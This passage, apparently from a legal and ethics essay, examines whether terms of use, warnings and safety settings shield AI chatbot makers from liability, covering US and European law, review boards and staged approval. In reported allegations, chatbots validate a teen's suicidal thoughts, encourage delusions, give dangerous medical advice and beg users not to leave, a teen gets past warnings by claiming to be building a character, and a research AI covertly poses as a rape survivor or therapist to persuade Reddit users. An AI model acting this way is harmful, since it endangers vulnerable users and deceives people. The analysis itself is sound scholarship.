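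The case also concerned injuries that the men inflicted on purpose, whereas most AI products only create a chance of harm. An AI company would come closer to deliberate injury if it sold a companion mode that encouraged users to starve themselves. Even if an adult fully understood that mode and consented to it, her consent would not justify selling it. Ana's setting is much milder because, like skiing without a helmet, it removes some protection against a danger she may never encounter.

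## What terms, warnings and waivers do in law

When someone sues an AI company over harm to a user, the company may argue that the user accepted its terms. This defense succeeds only if the user and the company formed a contract, the contract covers this kind of harm, the law lets people give up claims for such harm, and the contract binds whoever is suing. American courts have often ruled on whether a contract was formed, but have barely begun to apply the other three conditions to AI. In Europe, legislation largely determines which claims people can give up.

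### Whether a click forms a contract

Hardly anyone reads online terms, and US courts don't require users to. They ask whether the user had fair notice of the terms and did something that showed agreement. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sorted online agreements into four types.

| Type | How the user supposedly agrees | What courts usually do |
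|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | By using the site | Refuse to enforce it |
| Sign-in wrap | By pressing a button near a link to the terms | Examine the design of the screen |
| Clickwrap | By clicking or ticking a box to accept terms shown in a pop-up | Enforce it |
| Scrollwrap | By scrolling through all the terms and then clicking | Enforce it |

Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription in January 2020 to ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. The company paused its charges when the pandemic closed the gyms, and she sued after the charges resumed. ClassPass argued that she had agreed to terms requiring arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. Its first notice of those terms was in the smallest print on the screen. Similar notices appeared on the next two screens, where the buttons read "Continue" and "Redeem now". Two of the three judges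 held that pressing those buttons did not clearly show agreement, while the third thought she had agreed on all three screens.

In April 2025, the Ninth Circuit also held that users of JustAnswer, a question-and-answer site, had not agreed to arbitrate, although one judge urged the court to reconsider its approach, according to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*. In August 2026, it held the same for buyers of SimpliSafe's home-security hardware because the terms were not conspicuous enough (Ninth Circuit, 2026).

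A slightly different screen can change the outcome. In *Blackburn v. ClassPass USA LLC*, the Northern District of California sent another ClassPass customer to arbitration. Her screen had a clear heading and set the terms apart in bold, underlined type, the legal scholar Goldman (2026) explains in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?*.

Courts now apply these rules to chatbots. Austin Skaggs sued xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, alleging that it had disclosed private information he typed in. xAI wanted to move the case to Texas, as its terms provided, but a federal judge in California refused in August 2026. Goldman reports in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed* that the judge thought Skaggs should have expected some terms, since he had opened an optional account and used it repeatedly. But the notice on the sign-up page came after the line "Already have an account?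 Sign in", which gave a new user little reason to read further. On the chat page, the notice was at the bottom of the screen, below a lot of empty space.

These rulings give users limited protection because companies can easily fix the defects. Goldman recommends putting the notice above the sign-up buttons or, better still, asking for a second click. A company that does so will probably have a contract with its users, even if they know no more about its terms than Skaggs did.

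Terms that a company can change later can also be harder to enforce. In another case that Goldman describes, a federal appeals court refused in August 2026 to enforce an arbitration clause against tenants who paid their rent through a website. The tenants had ticked a box, but the company could rewrite the terms at any time, and anyone who visited the site to check for changes was already bound by them. KQED reports that in another dispute, xAI is arguing that users accepted revised terms when they clicked "Got it" on a notice and kept using their accounts. The users deny that they agreed.

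Most US states also let minors cancel most contracts, and California's Family Code extends this right to the heirs of a minor who dies. Some courts have nevertheless held minors to a website's terms when they kept using the site. This matters because many of the lawsuits against chatbot makers concern teenagers.

### Whether the terms cover the harm

The mother of a Texas teenager told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration. She said the company relied on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. The company denied claiming that the cap applied to her case.

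The next month, a federal magistrate judge in Texas let one minor's claims against the company proceed in court after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause didn't cover them (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). The finding concerned only that child's claims under that clause, so other injured users may still have to arbitrate.

A user who agrees to an arbitration clause can still bring a claim, to an arbitrator instead of a court. The arbitrator can award damages for an injury as a court can, but the hearing is private and the loser can seldom appeal. A user might therefore be bound by an arbitration clause even if the contract's limits on liability are invalid.

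The phrase "at your sole risk" is harder to interpret. California courts enforce a release of a company's own negligence only if its wording is clear and explicit, and they interpret ambiguous wording against whoever drafted it. The phrase mentions neither negligence nor injury, so a court might apply it to a user who lost an afternoon because of a wrong answer but not to one who was hospitalized.

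### Which claims people can give up

In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), Hugo Tunkl had to sign a release before a university hospital would admit him. It waived his right to sue over the negligence of the hospital's employees, provided the hospital had chosen them with care. A jury found that he knew, or should have known, what he was signing. The California Supreme Court still held the release invalid, so better disclosure would not have made it valid.

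The court described the kind of business that cannot use such a release. The business is suitable for public regulation and offers the public an important service that people often can't do without. It has more bargaining power than its customers and gives them a standard contract, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence. Its customers are also under its control and exposed to its carelessness. A release can be invalid even if the business lacks some of these features.

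California courts have generally upheld releases for gyms and scuba lessons, because people can do without them. Like the hospital, the maker of Ana's companion chatbot offers the public standard terms with no option to pay for protection, but most people can do without a companion app, as they can without a gym. A chatbot that people consult about symptoms because they can't afford a doctor is closer to the hospital. But its maker could reply that it never has physical control of anyone, and that regulators don't treat it as a medical provider.

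Some claims can't be waived, whatever the business. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code invalidates contracts that excuse people from responsibility for their own fraud, willful injury or violation of law, so a company that broke the state's companion chatbot law shouldn't be able to use its terms to avoid liability. In 2007, in a case about a disabled girl who drowned at a city summer camp, the California Supreme Court held that a release generally can't cover gross negligence (an extreme departure from ordinary care) either. In 2025, it applied section 1668 to clauses that only limit damages for willful injury. A $100 cap on damages would therefore not protect an AI company that injured someone deliberately, but most of these lawsuits allege carelessness or bad design.

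The strictest US rule applies to sellers of products. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, neither a seller's disclaimer nor a buyer's waiver defeats an otherwise valid claim that a new product injured someone. A carmaker can't escape liability for defective brakes by having buyers sign a waiver. The rule covers injuries to people, so a company has more freedom to limit its liability for lost money. If the shop owner's AI agent pays a forged invoice, the contract may well leave her with the loss.

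### Garcia and the question of what counts as a product

The legal force of a chatbot's terms could therefore depend on whether the chatbot is a product. The best-known ruling on that question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after what she alleges was an addictive relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

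On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also allowed a claim for failure to warn, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She was not ready to decide that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution might protect from such lawsuits.

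Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between design and expression "completely nonsensical" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He has a point about chatbots that flatter their users, since the flattery is speech but also results from how the company trained the model. A lack of age checks is easier to separate from the conversation, though Goldman thinks the Constitution also prevents the government from requiring such checks.

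In the order, the judge decided only whether the case could continue, and for that purpose assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. Rinkerman (2026) reports in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that the parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, with most terms undisclosed. No court found that the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The company argued for dismissal mainly on free speech and product law grounds, so we can also learn little from the case about whether a user's agreement can protect a chatbot maker.

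### Accepting a risk without signing anything

A company can also argue assumption of risk, the defense that the injured person knowingly and freely accepted the danger. This defense doesn't always require a contract. In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), Kendra Knight lost a finger after a collision in an informal game of touch football. The California Supreme Court rejected her claim because rough contact is part of the game and players have no duty to one another to eliminate it. They must still not make the game more dangerous than it has to be.

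An AI company might argue that occasional wrong answers are part of using a chatbot, just as collisions are part of football. That seems reasonable if the chatbot warns users that it makes errors and makes no more than it has to. The argument is less convincing if the company trained the chatbot to sound confident when guessing, because that would add to the ordinary danger.

*Knight* treats a second kind of case differently, where the company breached its duty to protect the user but she knew of the danger and went ahead. In these cases, California courts usually compare the two sides' fault. If a jury put Ana's loss at $200,000 and her share of the blame at 30%, she would recover $140,000. Her knowledge would reduce her damages but not release the company from its duty, so it would work more like carelessness than consent.

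In either kind of case, it matters which danger the person knew about. Like Dorfman's novice marathon runner, a user who knows that chatbots make mistakes, but doesn't know that a chatbot will encourage her delusions, has not chosen to face that second risk.

### When a warning is enough

US product law treats designing a safe product and warning about its dangers as separate duties. A clear warning can be enough when the danger is inseparable from the product's use. For example, a life-saving drug may have side effects that no manufacturer can remove, so the manufacturer has to tell doctors or patients about them. Sellers generally don't have to warn about obvious dangers, such as a knife's sharp edge.

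A warning is usually not enough to avoid liability if a reasonable change to the design would have removed most of the danger. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tire to a 16.5-inch wheel, despite a label on the tire warning never to do so. The tire exploded and injured him. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the manufacturer's liability because the jury could find that a safer design was available. People miss warnings, forget them or get distracted, and a safer tire would have protected the mechanic anyway.

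The same reasoning could apply to companion chatbots. Suppose a company knows that its companion begs users not to leave, and that it could stop this without making the product noticeably worse. Warning Ana that "people can become dependent" would then be a poor substitute for stopping the begging. Her lawyers could cite the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which warnings about flattering chatbots made people more suspicious but hardly changed the chatbot's influence on them.

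Safer designs have drawbacks too. Some people may talk to a chatbot about suicide only because it doesn't immediately send them elsewhere. A plaintiff needs to show that the alternative design would have been safer overall, which is harder than showing that one more safety message was technically possible.

### Raine and the terms of use as a defense

OpenAI has relied on its terms more directly in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, guided him through tying a noose and offered to help write a suicide note. Their *First Amended Complaint* brings claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

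OpenAI answered in November 2025, denying that it caused Adam's death and saying he had been at risk of self-harm for years before he used ChatGPT. Carrier Management (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product and noted that its policies forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI pointed to the clauses in its terms on sole risk and on relying on output.

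The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Adam's parents say he easily got around the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions, such as that he was building a character.

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times is a stronger defense than its claim that he misused the product. If true, the first claim is relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care and whether the chatbot caused his death, even if he had never accepted any terms. The misuse claim is weaker because product law generally expects a manufacturer to guard against misuse it can foresee, and OpenAI showed that it had foreseen conversations about self-harm by banning them and preparing crisis messages for them.

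The sole-risk clause has further problems. Adam was a minor, so his heirs may be able to cancel the contract. If ChatGPT counts as a product, the rule against waivers by product buyers would also apply. OpenAI's better argument may be that ChatGPT is a service that delivers speech. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, argues that the Constitution protects chatbot output, which could defeat most of these claims regardless of the terms.

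No ruling on the terms appears to have followed so far. In early February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with other cases about ChatGPT and mental health. The group had 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), or 12 according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), which reports that the judge paused them until a trial judge took over. The group has since grown, and the lawyers who filed four more suits in October expect them to join it.

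Newer cases may test the clauses about relying on ChatGPT's answers. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. If the allegations are true, courts may have to decide how much weight a user's promise not to rely on ChatGPT alone carries when ChatGPT gives medical advice anyway.

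### People who never accepted the terms

A contract normally binds only the people who made it, but it can affect a dead user's relatives. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a California student drowned during a scuba class after signing a release. The court held that he could not sign away his parents' own right to sue over his death. But by agreeing to bear the risk, he had released the organizers from their duty of care toward him, so his parents had no breach to sue over. Relatives of an adult chatbot user could face the same obstacle if the user had agreed to a valid release.

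Third parties are in a stronger position than users, because a user can't give up someone else's claims. The widow suing over the Florida State University shooting alleges that OpenAI sold a defective product and was negligent in leaving the gunman with access to it, Rinkerman reports. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt a different suit, over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that related state court proceedings would not resolve every claim. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

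State governments have not agreed to the terms either. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI presented harmful products as safe, especially to parents. The states say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states still have to prove these allegations.

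An arbitration clause should not stop the states from suing. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that an employee's agreement to arbitrate did not prevent a federal agency from suing his employer, even to win money for him. The states are enforcing their own laws in much the same way. A disclaimer deep in the terms is also a weak defense against a deception claim if the company's public statements gave parents the opposite impression.

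### Europe

European consumer law gives less weight to the wording of the contract. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term that the consumer could not negotiate does not bind her if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against her. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that limit a company's liability when its act or omission kills or injures a consumer, and those that force consumers into certain kinds of arbitration. The list is only a guide, so a court still has to assess the term, but a company would struggle to defend an exclusion of liability for injury.

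The UK is stricter about negligence. Section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from using a consumer contract or notice to exclude or restrict liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It also provides that a person has not voluntarily accepted a risk merely because she agreed to such a term or knew about it. Parliament has in effect distinguished knowing about a risk from consenting to it, so a user who read and fully understood "at your sole risk" would keep her claim.

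The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Contracts cannot exclude or limit this liability. The original 1985 directive contained the same ban, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and can also cover older products that are substantially updated after that date.

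The new directive covers medically recognized harm to psychological health as well as physical injury. According to its preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A court may still reduce the damages if the injured person was partly to blame. The maker also has a defense if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict it. That defense could apply to unknown effects of new AI features, but hardly to emotional dependence, which researchers have described for years.

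ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money lost through the agent's mistakes. The shop owner with the forged invoice would have to rely on her contract or on ordinary negligence law to recover her money.

Member states have to put the directive into their own law, and not all of them are ready. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on November 12, but as of December 4 the government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A directive binds governments, so an injured person generally cannot use it directly against a company. Until Austria passes its law, its courts will have to apply the old one, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

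The EU has also withdrawn a proposed AI liability directive that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this leaves, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament's centrist parties are divided over reviving such rules.

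### Ana's three acts in court

Suppose Ana becomes dependent on her companion, develops severe depression that a psychiatrist diagnoses, and sues the company. The table uses California law for the United States and, for Europe, assumes the new directive is in force where she lives.

| What Ana did | In California | In Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the terms | She probably formed a contract and may have to arbitrate. "At your sole risk" may be too vague to release negligence, and should not defeat a product claim. | The terms can't exclude liability for injury from a defective product. In the UK, they can't exclude liability for injury caused by negligence either. |
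| Closed the warning | It may satisfy the duty to warn if it was clear and prominent enough. It does not excuse a design the company could reasonably have made safer. | It affects what safety people can expect, but cannot by itself make a defective product safe. |
| Turned on fewer interruptions | This is the company's best evidence that she accepted a risk, provided the setting explained it. More likely, it would reduce her damages. | It may reduce her damages if she was at fault, but she has not given up her claim. |

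The setting matters most because it shows what Ana knew and chose. If the page explained that the interruptions protect people against dependence, a jury might blame her for much of what followed. If it described only "a smoother experience", she could argue that the company had persuaded her to switch off a safeguard without telling her what it was for.

Even if none of the three acts bars Ana's claim, she could still lose. She would have to show that the companion's design made her ill, and her depression might have begun before she downloaded it. The company would ask about her job, her family and her earlier health, as OpenAI did about Adam Raine's history. The new directive lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases, but the company can try to rebut it. California courts offer her no such general presumption, so her medical records and chat logs might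 matter more than anything she clicked.

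## Independent review and other protections that do not rest on consent

If Ana sues over her depression, a court will decide long afterward whether the company should have designed her companion differently. Medical research volunteers are protected earlier. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally regulated research on people before it starts, and it can refuse even if every volunteer would consent. The company did not need anyone's approval before offering Ana a setting with fewer safety interruptions.

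### How a review board decides

US boards follow the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share, including the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may take part in its review only to answer the board's questions. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a rejection.

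Suppose university researchers want to give Ana's setting to 500 volunteers for three months. The board would ask whether the researchers had made the risks as small as sound research allows. They could probably study the effect of removing the suggestions to take a break without also removing the crisis line, so the board would tell them to keep it. The remaining risks would have to be reasonable in relation to any benefits to the volunteers and the importance of what the researchers might learn. Selection has to be fair, so the researchers could not recruit mainly from a forum for lonely people just because volunteers were easy to find there. They would also need to get informed consent and protect the volunteers' privacy. The board would probably want them to monitor the volunteers' sleep and mood during the study.

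A study has to pass all of these tests, so the board cannot approve one whose risks are needlessly high, even if the consent form is perfect. After studies begin, the board normally reviews the riskier ones at least once a year, and it can suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm.

Boards do much less to protect people outside the study. Under the Common Rule, they must weigh risks to participants and ignore the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn, such as effects on public policy. A board could therefore approve a study of how to make chatbots more persuasive without considering what companies might do with the results.

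### Research without consent

A board can excuse researchers from obtaining consent if five conditions hold:

1. The study involves no more than minimal risk, which is roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the study if they had to obtain consent.
3. If the study uses identifiable information or samples, it could not practicably use unidentifiable ones.
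4. Going without consent will not harm the participants' rights or welfare.
5. Where appropriate, the researchers will give participants more information afterward.

Even when researchers don't need people's permission, they may have reason to tell them they are in a study. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* points out that many people still want to know, and argues that telling them is a way of respecting them.

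A board's judgment matters more when participants cannot protect themselves. Kaye describes research during obstetric emergencies, when illness and medication can impair a woman's understanding and doctors often have no time to explain in detail. Because she may be unable to assess the risk properly, someone else should do so beforehand.

Federal rules ban making research participants sign away legal claims. OHRP and FDA, the two agencies that oversee the boards, explained in draft guidance that the ban also covers wording that has, or appears to have, the general effect of freeing someone from liability for negligence. A research form therefore probably could not include the phrase "at your sole risk", even if a court would find it too vague to enforce as a release.

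This ban preserves a participant's claim but does not guarantee her any money. If a study involves more than minimal risk, the consent form must explain whether compensation is available for injuries, but the study does not have to offer any.

### How consistently boards judge risk

Federal rules generally let a board approve a study that offers children no direct benefit only if the risk is minimal or a minor increase over minimal. For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned the chairs of 188 US boards in 2002 and asked how they would classify various procedures on healthy 11-year-olds. The table leaves out the chairs who did not know how to classify a procedure.

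| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase over minimal | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyogram, a test of muscles and nerves | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

Based on these answers, 59% of the chairs would have had to reject the drug study if it offered no direct benefit, while 37% could have approved it. The rule compares a study's risks with those of daily life, and a child faces about the same risk of death on a car trip across town in rush hour, so the majority seem to have been too strict. One in ten chairs also departed from federal guidance by counting payment as a direct benefit to the child. A board that did so could, in principle, justify a larger risk by offering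 more money.

The survey covered only board chairs, and discussion among a whole board may bring members' views closer together. Shah and colleagues also suggest that the chairs lacked data on some risks, particularly psychological ones. A board reviewing companion chatbots would have the same problem.

There is even less evidence that boards protect people. Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of 43 studies of US boards found inconsistent decisions and inefficiency, but no study that evaluated whether review was effective. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covered 198 papers, of which 147 assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants, perhaps because processes are easier to count.

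The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found a similar gap. Its report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the agencies overseeing about 2,300 boards had not assessed how well those boards protect participants. OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds. The agencies have since consulted experts on how to measure effectiveness, but HHS has not adopted a new approach. In December 2025, OHRP said that staff cuts were slowing its plans to choose inspections by risk.

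### Delay, profit and missing evidence

Researchers often complain that boards hold up useful work. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) found that review was likely to be burdensome in one situation, when several local boards had to review the same study. Since 2020, the government has required most federally supported studies that involve several US institutions to use a single board.

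That change may make another problem worse. More of the work is going to independent boards, which don't belong to the institutions doing the research and have more experience of acting as the single board. Their share of the drug research in GAO's data rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while private equity investment helped consolidate the business into fewer companies. Some policymakers fear that these boards will approve studies too readily because they earn more when they review more. In an undercover test of three independent boards that GAO reported in 2009, one board, which later closed, approved a study of a medical device that did not exist.

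University boards have this conflict too, because their universities want the research grants. But the FDA had been inspecting too few independent boards. It found that they reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

Defenders of review can explain why there is so little evidence on outcomes. A direct test would compare reviewed studies with unreviewed ones, and few people would volunteer for the second group. Researchers may also drop dangerous ideas before a board sees them. The Tuskegee study is one example of what happened without proper review. US government researchers followed hundreds of Black men, many of whom had syphilis. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men until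 a news report exposed the study in 1972. Congress responded with the 1974 law that requires review boards.

This history is a good reason to have someone outside the project ask, before anyone gets hurt, whether the researchers could run the study more safely, but a weaker reason to trust a board's fine distinctions between risks. If AI companies had to submit risky features for review, an inspector should choose some cases to re-examine, and the companies should not be able to pick the most lenient board.

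### Whether review is paternalistic

Suppose Billy had carefully studied the form for his brain implant trial, instead of barely skimming it, and still wanted to join. If a board had rejected the trial as too dangerous, he would have lost an option he understood and wanted. The board's decision would seem paternalistic, because it would interfere with his choice for his own good.

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that is close to collapse. A passerby may stop him to make sure he knows of the danger. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* explains that the philosopher Joel Feinberg did not consider this "soft" paternalism to be paternalism, because the passerby only assumes, until he learns otherwise, that the man has not chosen the risk. Hard paternalism would keep the man off the bridge even after he showed he understood the danger. Feinberg rejected hard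 paternalism, but in *Harm to Self* (1986) he demanded stronger evidence of a voluntary choice when the danger was greater.

The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope objects that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to justify restrictions that are really hard paternalism. This could happen if the standard for a voluntary choice were so high that nobody facing a deadly risk could meet it. Checking whether people had chosen freely would then have the same effect as forbidding them to go ahead.

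A review board also can't check whether each volunteer understands the risk, because it makes one decision for everyone who might join. In *Facing up to Paternalism in Research Ethics* (2007), Miller and Wertheimer say that bioethicists have failed to understand how pervasively paternalistic research ethics is. They defend some of this protection by considering the whole group. Some volunteers will understand the risk and others won't, and if nobody can tell them apart with reasonable effort, one rule has to cover both. Limiting the risk can then be justified if it prevents serious harm to people who haven't validly consented and burdens the others only slightly. Volunteers who do understand the risk lose the option to take it, but the limit is there to protect the people who haven't validly consented rather than them.

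The strength of this argument depends on how hard it is to tell users apart. A company could ask Ana one question to check whether she knows what the interruptions are for. If that reliably identified the users who understood, there would be less reason to restrict them along with everyone else. But a quiz in the settings menu can't show whether she will still be able to weigh the risk at two in the morning, six months later.

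Resnik and Parasidis (2013), in *Waiving legal rights in research*, apply the group argument to the ban on signing away legal claims. Competent adults may not fully understand the legal and medical consequences, so the ban protects them as a group. The case for the ban is weaker, they argue, where a comprehensive program compensates injured participants and asks them to give up some legal rights in return. An AI company could offer a similar bargain, with guaranteed payments for certain injuries. A $100 cap on damages, by contrast, limits what an injured user can claim without promising her anything.

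Other writers openly defend hard paternalism. *Reconsidering paternalism in clinical research* (2018) argues that hard paternalism, supported by a deeper principle of fairness, justifies limits on research risk even when some volunteers want to help others. The philosopher Robert Steel, by contrast, thinks a study with very unfavorable risks can treat its participants acceptably if its goals and choice of volunteers are sensitive enough to their values. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* discusses his view and replies that research ethics has long accepted some limits on autonomy.

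Most decisions about AI settings can be made without resolving this dispute. The group argument is enough to justify keeping a crisis line in Ana's companion, because the burden on well-informed adults is an occasional unwanted message. A ban on companion chatbots would need a much stronger defense, because people who understand and enjoy them would lose something they value.

### Experiments on people who did not know

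For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. It showed one group fewer of their friends' positive posts and another group fewer of the negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words themselves, a change of about 0.1%.

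The paper said users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Forbes later reported that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Hancock worked at Cornell University, whose review board decided it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. The journal then published an expression of concern about the lack of proper consent or any chance to opt out.

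A board might well have approved the experiment without full consent, as the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued at the time. The experiment seems able to have met the conditions for such approval, since the average effect was tiny and telling people which posts were missing would have spoiled the test. But a board could have asked the researchers to leave out teenagers and to tell all participants afterward. It could also have asked how the change might affect a user who was already depressed, which an average across 689,003 people can't show.

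The covert experiment on Reddit that came to light in 2025 is much harder to defend. Researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to post in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue with them. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI system posted about 1,700 comments in 404 discussions. The system sometimes posed as a rape survivor or a therapist, and adapted its arguments to what users had revealed about themselves online.

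The forum's members had agreed to have their views challenged, but its rules barred undisclosed AI comments, so they had reason to think the challengers were people. The researchers argued that knowing how AI persuades people in real conditions was important enough to justify breaking the rule. People may indeed respond differently when they know they are in a study, but the researchers had other ways to learn about AI persuasion. Velez and colleagues tested covert arguments on people who had at least signed up for a study. Sen and colleagues note that medical researchers who deliberately expose volunteers to a disease must first show that no other method would work.

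An ethics committee reviewed the Zurich project. The university said the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead. A US institutional review board can stop a study under its authority. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments on adults from full review, but a deceptive experiment qualifies for the exemption only if participants agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them.

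Sen and colleagues compare the Reddit experiment with a 2021 case in which University of Minnesota researchers sent flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, without telling them. They suggest borrowing standards from medical challenge studies, which deliberately infect healthy volunteers and must keep the infection from spreading to others. The AISI test that reached a real software maintainer lacked that kind of containment.

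Useful research on AI products can pass independent review. MIT's review board approved a four-week ChatGPT experiment that the university ran with OpenAI, and the participants knew they were in a study.

### Approval in stages

The EU's AI Act combines consent with official approval. As adopted in 2024, it allows companies to test certain high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, on people in real-world conditions. A company must submit a plan to a national authority, though in some countries it can go ahead if the authority does not answer within 30 days. Participants must normally give informed consent and can leave without giving a reason. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reports.

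A text-based companion like Ana's is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, so these rules would not protect her. They would also suit her case badly, because nobody can reverse three months of growing dependence the way an employer can reconsider a rejected application.

Utah is trying a more gradual approach to medical AI. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

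Having physicians examine each decision protects the first patients whether or not they understand how the AI system works. It should also catch common mistakes without waiting for someone to get hurt. Rare harms, however, may not appear among the first patients. Suppose a system seriously harms 1 patient in 2,000. The chance that at least one of the first *n* patients is harmed this way is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^*n*, or about 5% for 100 patients and 22% for 500. The state would need about 6,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing one case.

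A clean record after 500 patients is therefore good evidence against frequent serious harm, but not against rare harm. That may be enough for acne creams, whose worst effects are usually limited. A companion chatbot would need larger stages, and also longer ones because dependence can take months to develop. Its maker should also have to return to the earlier stage after a major update.

### A million users

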